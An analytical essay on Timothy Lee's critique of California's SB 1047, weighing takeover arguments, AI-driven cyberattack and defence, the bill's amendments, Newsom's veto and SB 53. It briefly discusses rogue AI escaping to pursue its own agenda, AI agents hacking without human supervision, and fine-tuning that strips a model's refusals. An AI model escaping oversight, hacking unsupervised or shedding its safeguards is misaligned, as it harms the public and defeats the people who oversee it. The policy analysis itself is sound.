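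Lee also accepted much of Yudkowsky and Soares's third claim, that engineers grow AI systems through training without understanding what develops inside them, and so can't make them reliably follow instructions or share human values. But he used it to argue against their second claim. If some systems are too complex for anyone to predict, he argued, then a superintelligence couldn't predict living cells, battles or elections either. It would have to run experiments like everyone else, and those take time.

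Most of the review argues that intelligence doesn't automatically confer power. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi made the atomic bomb possible, but politicians stayed in charge because only a government could gather the resources to enrich the uranium. A rogue AI would likewise start with far fewer resources than the governments and companies it wanted to displace. Chess, the source of many of Yudkowsky and Soares's analogies, differs because both players start with equal forces and can see the whole board.

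Lee expected the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rival labs catching up in a few months. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk co-written by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that AI systems tend to pass through the human level quickly. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the best. Go has simple rules, so the example doesn't refute Lee, but it suggests that AI might not stay only slightly smarter than people for long.

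As a last line of defence, Lee thought people could ask other AI models for help against a rogue one, just as a person can hold their own against a chess computer by running another copy and playing the moves it recommends. He also thought they could use prompts or fine-tuning to make copies that were willing to defend them. This argument has a more serious problem, because he had just agreed that nobody can reliably make these systems do what people want. If that's true, the advisers may be untrustworthy too, and copies of a single model could easily share its faults. Lee could reply that imperfect control over many different systems is enough. That may be right, but he didn't argue for it, and he admitted that it was hard to be sure about any of this before superintelligent AI exists.

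Opinion has since moved somewhat against Lee. The Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that researchers increasingly found it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) described AI agents hacking computer systems without human supervision. These hacks make harm from poorly supervised AI look much less speculative than it did in 2024, but they don't show that an AI could gain the physical resources Lee thinks it would need.

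### Attack and defence in 2026

Lee argued that the same models that attackers could misuse would also help defenders. In July 2024 he wrote that the defensive uses of language models "might vastly outweigh" the offensive ones and make the internet safer overall. Narayanan and Kapoor were more confident. As Lee recounted in "Six principles", they saw "every reason to expect" that defenders would keep their advantage. They argued that hackers have long had automated tools for finding bugs, but so have software developers and testers, and on balance the tools have improved security. One reader of Understanding AI replied, "You don't know this, you just hope it's true."

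There is now some evidence of such risks. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system, and had turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic announced this in April 2026, twenty months after the professors had warned that catastrophic risks could emerge within years.

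The old bug is a good example for Lee's case, because developers can repair a flaw once they know about it. But the discovery helped them only because the people with the model wanted such flaws fixed. A hostile government with the same model could have kept the flaws secret and exploited them. The findings show that AI can be very valuable to defenders, but they are little evidence of whether defenders or attackers gain more overall.

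Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release, as Schneier reported, and limited it to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure.

Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody then fixes it. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, expected the defence to win "eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and major internet services, which companies can patch quickly. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to patch, and the two writers thought there might be a few years of constant hacks first. Hendrycks similarly said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, partly because a change in one place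 can cause failures elsewhere.

So Lee could be right about the internet overall but wrong about the systems most relevant to SB 1047. The bill's cyberattack provision specifically covered attacks on critical infrastructure, where defenders are slowest. The air gaps he recommended would help only the plants that have them.

The Mythos release also counts against his case for open weights. Anthropic could give defenders a head start because it kept the weights to itself. If a company publishes the weights of a model like this, attackers get it on the same day as everyone else. Open release does reach small software projects and local utilities that would never be among 50 chosen partners. But for a model that finds flaws much faster than people can repair them, a few months' warning is probably worth more than that wider access.

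The evidence from biology supports Lee more. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and published it in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is what one would expect if laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued. The trial doesn't rule out a small effect, and it didn't include trained biologists or the considerably stronger models released since mid-2025. It also doesn't show whether AI favours defenders in biology, because nobody in the trial was trying to stop an attack.

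## Did Lee's case survive the amendments, and did it matter to the veto?

Wiener had narrowed the bill before Lee wrote about it. The version the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to one trained with that much compute in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so the performance test would have covered smaller and cheaper models every year. Critics also feared that officials would use their power over the compute threshold to lower it.

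The version of 5 June dropped the performance test and added the $100 million minimum. Lee called this a big concession. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote the next day in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change "severely weakens" it. The dollar minimum also made the officials' power over the compute threshold much less threatening. Mowshowitz wrote in his August guide that 10^26 operations would almost certainly cost less than $100 million by 2027, when officials could first adjust the threshold. Lowering it would then have no effect, because the cheaper models would still fall below the dollar minimum.

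### Would the $100 million minimum have made the bill toothless?

Lee thought the concession answered some critics but might leave the bill "toothless". Computing power was getting cheaper, and companies had recently released mid-sized models that outperformed the largest models of the previous generation. If both trends continued, he wrote in Understanding AI, companies might never want to spend $100 million on training a model. That would delight people who like open-weight models, but not those who feared a takeover.

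By a rough estimate, this could happen quickly. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, by December 2026 a developer could match a mid-2024 model trained with 10^26 operations using about 2.8 × 10^25. At Lee's estimate of 2024 computing prices, that would cost about $28 million, or less if prices fell.

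But this makes the bill ineffective only if companies keep the savings. If they spend the money on better models instead, the bill would still cover the leading models, and the first company to train a dangerous one would probably have to test it. The bill would miss later models from other companies that reached the same level for much less than $100 million. That's a serious weakness if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, because a model with that ability is just as dangerous when it costs less to train.

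Lee considered three ways that training costs could develop:

- **Costs stay below $100 million.** The bill would hardly matter to anyone.
- **Costs rise enormously.** Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had projected that companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training clusters by the end of the decade. Even Zuckerberg might then be unable to afford to give models away, with or without the bill.
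- **Costs pass $100 million but stay within Meta's reach.** Lee thought there was a good chance of something like this, and here the bill could produce the two-tier market he worried about.

Companies rarely publish what they spend on a training run, so it's hard to say how many of today's models would have met the bill's test. The bill never became law, and as of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

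There are two tiers, but the open one isn't much weaker. This doesn't refute Lee, because he was predicting what would happen if SB 1047 became law. If anything, it supports his assumption that open models could stay competitive if the law didn't restrict them.

Lee was thinking mainly of Meta when he made his forecast, but many of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. The bill's definition of a developer had no exception for foreign companies, but California would have struggled to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no assets in the state. If the bill had scared every American company out of publishing large models, the Chinese models would probably still exist, and open models would probably still not be far behind closed ones. The harm would have been real but smaller than Lee predicted, and it would have fallen mostly on people who need an American open model,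 for instance because their customers won't accept a Chinese one.

### The August amendments

The second round of amendments came after Lee's article. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with many of them, since the company had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for his employer, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. They went into the 19 August version, and the main ones all remained in *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text that the California Legislature sent to Newsom.

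| | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Main fines on developers | Possible even if nobody came to harm | Only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
| When a fine-tuner became responsible for the new model | At 3 × 10^25 operations | At 3 × 10^25 operations, if they also cost more than $10 million |
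| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board |
| Annual statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No penalty of perjury |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |
| Safety policy | Full copy to the regulator | Redacted copy to the public and the attorney general |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, and two of them addressed Ng's objections to the perjury clause and the new regulator. The requirements for earlier audits and published safety policies made it stricter.

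The $10 million minimum was new. A summary of the July text by the law firm Orrick (2024) gives the fine-tuning threshold only in computing operations. Calvin listed the minimum among the concessions to open source, and it did help people who build on other companies' models, because anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning had no duties as a developer. No agency could change that.

The $10 million minimum didn't help Meta, though. By Mowshowitz's reading, the original developer remained responsible for every fine-tuned version below the threshold. The minimum could even have made Meta's position slightly worse over time. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million, so a fine-tuner who reached the compute threshold would also have passed the $10 million minimum. Once prices fell by more than two-thirds, a fine-tuner could have reached the compute threshold for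 less than $10 million, and Meta would still have been responsible for the result.

This makes one of Wiener's reassurances misleading. According to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024), he said in early September that developers weren't responsible if someone tweaked an open model into what was effectively a different one. That was true of tweaks costing tens of millions of dollars, but Lee was worried about tweaks that cost a few dollars and remove a model's refusals.

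### The $600 million attack under the final text

A hypothetical company, Orchard, is a good test of how much the amendments changed. Orchard spends $200 million on computing power for an open-weight model. A stranger then cheaply removes the model's refusals and uses it to do $600 million of damage to the electricity grid.

Before the attack, Orchard would have been in a much better position than under the July text. The state could no longer have sought a $20 million fine just because Orchard's safety policy was poor. It could still have asked a court to order Orchard to fix the problem, but Calvin pointed out that California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. That would be hard to show for a model that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

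After the attack, the state could seek the same $20 million, but it would have to prove that Orchard had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure had caused the damage. Orchard's lawyers would know roughly how to argue such a case, because American courts have long applied the reasonable care standard to other products and activities. They would also have a better chance with the argument Lee had asked about in July, that the model's benefits made the risk reasonable.

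Under the final text, courts would consider, among other things, how a developer's safety policy compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The comparison could hurt Orchard because many of those companies would keep their weights private, monitor their customers and cut off those who misused the model. Orchard can't do any of that for a copy on someone else's computer, so it would have to convince the court that its testing before release was an adequate substitute.

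Two of the August changes concerned the link between the model and the harm. A developer was now responsible only if its model had "materially enabled" the attack. Calvin said a developer would not be responsible if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This exemption wouldn't help Orchard much, because an attacker with a few dollars couldn't build a $200 million model.

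The other change would have hurt Orchard. The July text excluded harm from information available elsewhere, while the final text excluded such harm only if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. Calvin's example was a model that pieces together obscure virology papers into instructions for a biological weapon. If the instructions for attacking the grid were scattered across technical manuals that only a specialist could use, Orchard might have escaped under the July text but not under the final one.

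Orchard would have one odd new defence. The final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes the stranger's copy, because the fine-tuning cost too little. Orchard would then, strangely, be responsible for a $15 million modification but not for a $5 one, and Mowshowitz assumed that the bill meant the opposite. The defence might still fail, because the safety policy had to deal with "post-training modifications", a term that included removing safeguards and had no minimum cost. The state could also argue that publishing the original model had materially enabled the attack.

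The amendments removed only the smaller threat. The final text still allowed the attorney general to seek damages for the $600 million loss, along with punitive damages. Orchard still couldn't use a contract to pass the liability on to its users, and it still couldn't release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would enable a critical harm. Lee's complaint about vague standards was weaker in September than in July, but his main complaint, that Meta would have to answer for copies it couldn't control, was almost as strong.

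Some critics of the bill thought the amendments had made it nearly acceptable for a world that didn't exist yet. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, Dean Ball imagined a world where open models had become too dangerous to release and Meta or another rich company released them anyway. In that world, he wrote, the amended bill would be among the "lightest touch" ways to reduce the danger. But he thought it was "manifestly not the world we live in today". Lee's position in July was similar.

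### What Lee wrote after the veto

Lee's next known article on the bill came out on 30 September, the day after the veto, so it was about the final version. He still thought the bill came close to banning large open-weight models, so the August amendments evidently hadn't changed his mind about the main problem.

That week the newsletter From the New World, whose author worked for an organisation that opposed the bill, quoted Lee in a list of "key quotes" alongside Newsom and the Democrats on the House science committee. In the passage, which probably comes from the 30 September article, Lee wrote that a takeover by superhuman AI "seems to have been the principal concern" for Hendrycks, and that Hendrycks had put his p(doom) at 80 percent. This is a more accurate description of Hendrycks's stated view than Lee's July wording.

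Opponents clearly found Lee's reporting useful. But the passage describes what a sponsor believed, not what Newsom should have done, and it appeared in the newsletter after he had decided.

### Newsom's reasons

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom came very close to making Lee's main argument. Covington & Burling, a law firm that followed the bill, reported that he was concerned about "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and about the competitiveness of California's AI industry.

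Newsom gave other reasons in the veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill* quoted his warning that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted better evidence too, and Gibson Dunn's *Regulating the Future* (2024) quoted his criticism that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

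Lee and Newsom agreed that a model's price is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, but they had different models in mind. Newsom was concerned about small, specialised ones that might be dangerous from the start. Lee was thinking of general-purpose models that would become cheaper every year. He raised this as a problem for people who feared existential risk, though he mostly didn't fear it himself. The two criticisms also lead to different laws. Taking Newsom's seriously might mean regulating many more models, including small open ones that SB 1047 left alone, which Lee would not have liked.

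Critics thought the performance test covered too much, so Wiener removed it in June. The test would have covered at least some cheaper models with the abilities of expensive ones, yet Newsom vetoed the bill partly because he thought it left out smaller models. Restoring the test wouldn't have fully satisfied him, since a small model could be dangerous in biology without matching the general performance of a huge one. But his veto left both small and large models without the bill's safeguards.

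Newsom's wish to regulate uses is closer to Lee's computer-chip analogy. But Lee published the analogy only after the veto, and Ng had made the same argument months earlier.

Newsom and Lee also handled the lack of evidence differently. Newsom said that California might well need to act without Congress, provided it relied on "empirical evidence and science". Lee gave his own reasons for thinking that a takeover was unlikely and that open models were valuable, but he didn't measure the danger or the benefit, or ask the state to wait for a study.

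There's no evidence that Lee influenced the veto. Newsom could have heard the argument about open models from many people with more political power, including Ng and Lofgren. Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Lee's July article is better evidence of critics' arguments at the time than of Newsom's reasons for the veto.

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of experts to propose a framework for the most advanced models. Wiener then introduced another bill, SB 53. The Senate first passed it 37 to 0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026.

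SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish reports on their models, and report regularly to the state (Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, 2025). Edwards (2025) noted in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* that the law doesn't require developers to test their models for safety and that its enforcement is much weaker. The law also has no general duty to be able to shut a model down. Wiener had planned independent audits from 2030, but the committee's September 2025 analysis lists them among the provisions he dropped to win over opponents. He also raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

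For open weights, the most important difference is that SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability provisions. SB 53 requires Meta to publish how it manages the risks of a large model, but not to take reasonable care to prevent a stranger's fine-tuned copy from helping with an attack. Ordinary negligence law still applies. With SB 53, California regulated the largest developers without the rule Lee disliked most, but gave up most of SB 1047's power to stop a dangerous release, whether the weights were open or closed.

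Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the strategy as starting with transparency and using it to build evidence, which fits Newsom's demand for evidence fairly well. Reason Foundation worries that companies may complete the reports as a formality, without learning anything.

The new law, SB 53, also shares the weakness that Lee noticed in the $100 million minimum. Its coverage depends partly on a fixed amount of training compute, so as developers become more efficient, it will miss new models that are just as capable as the ones it covers. The California Department of Technology has to recommend changes to the threshold every year, but the legislature has to make them.
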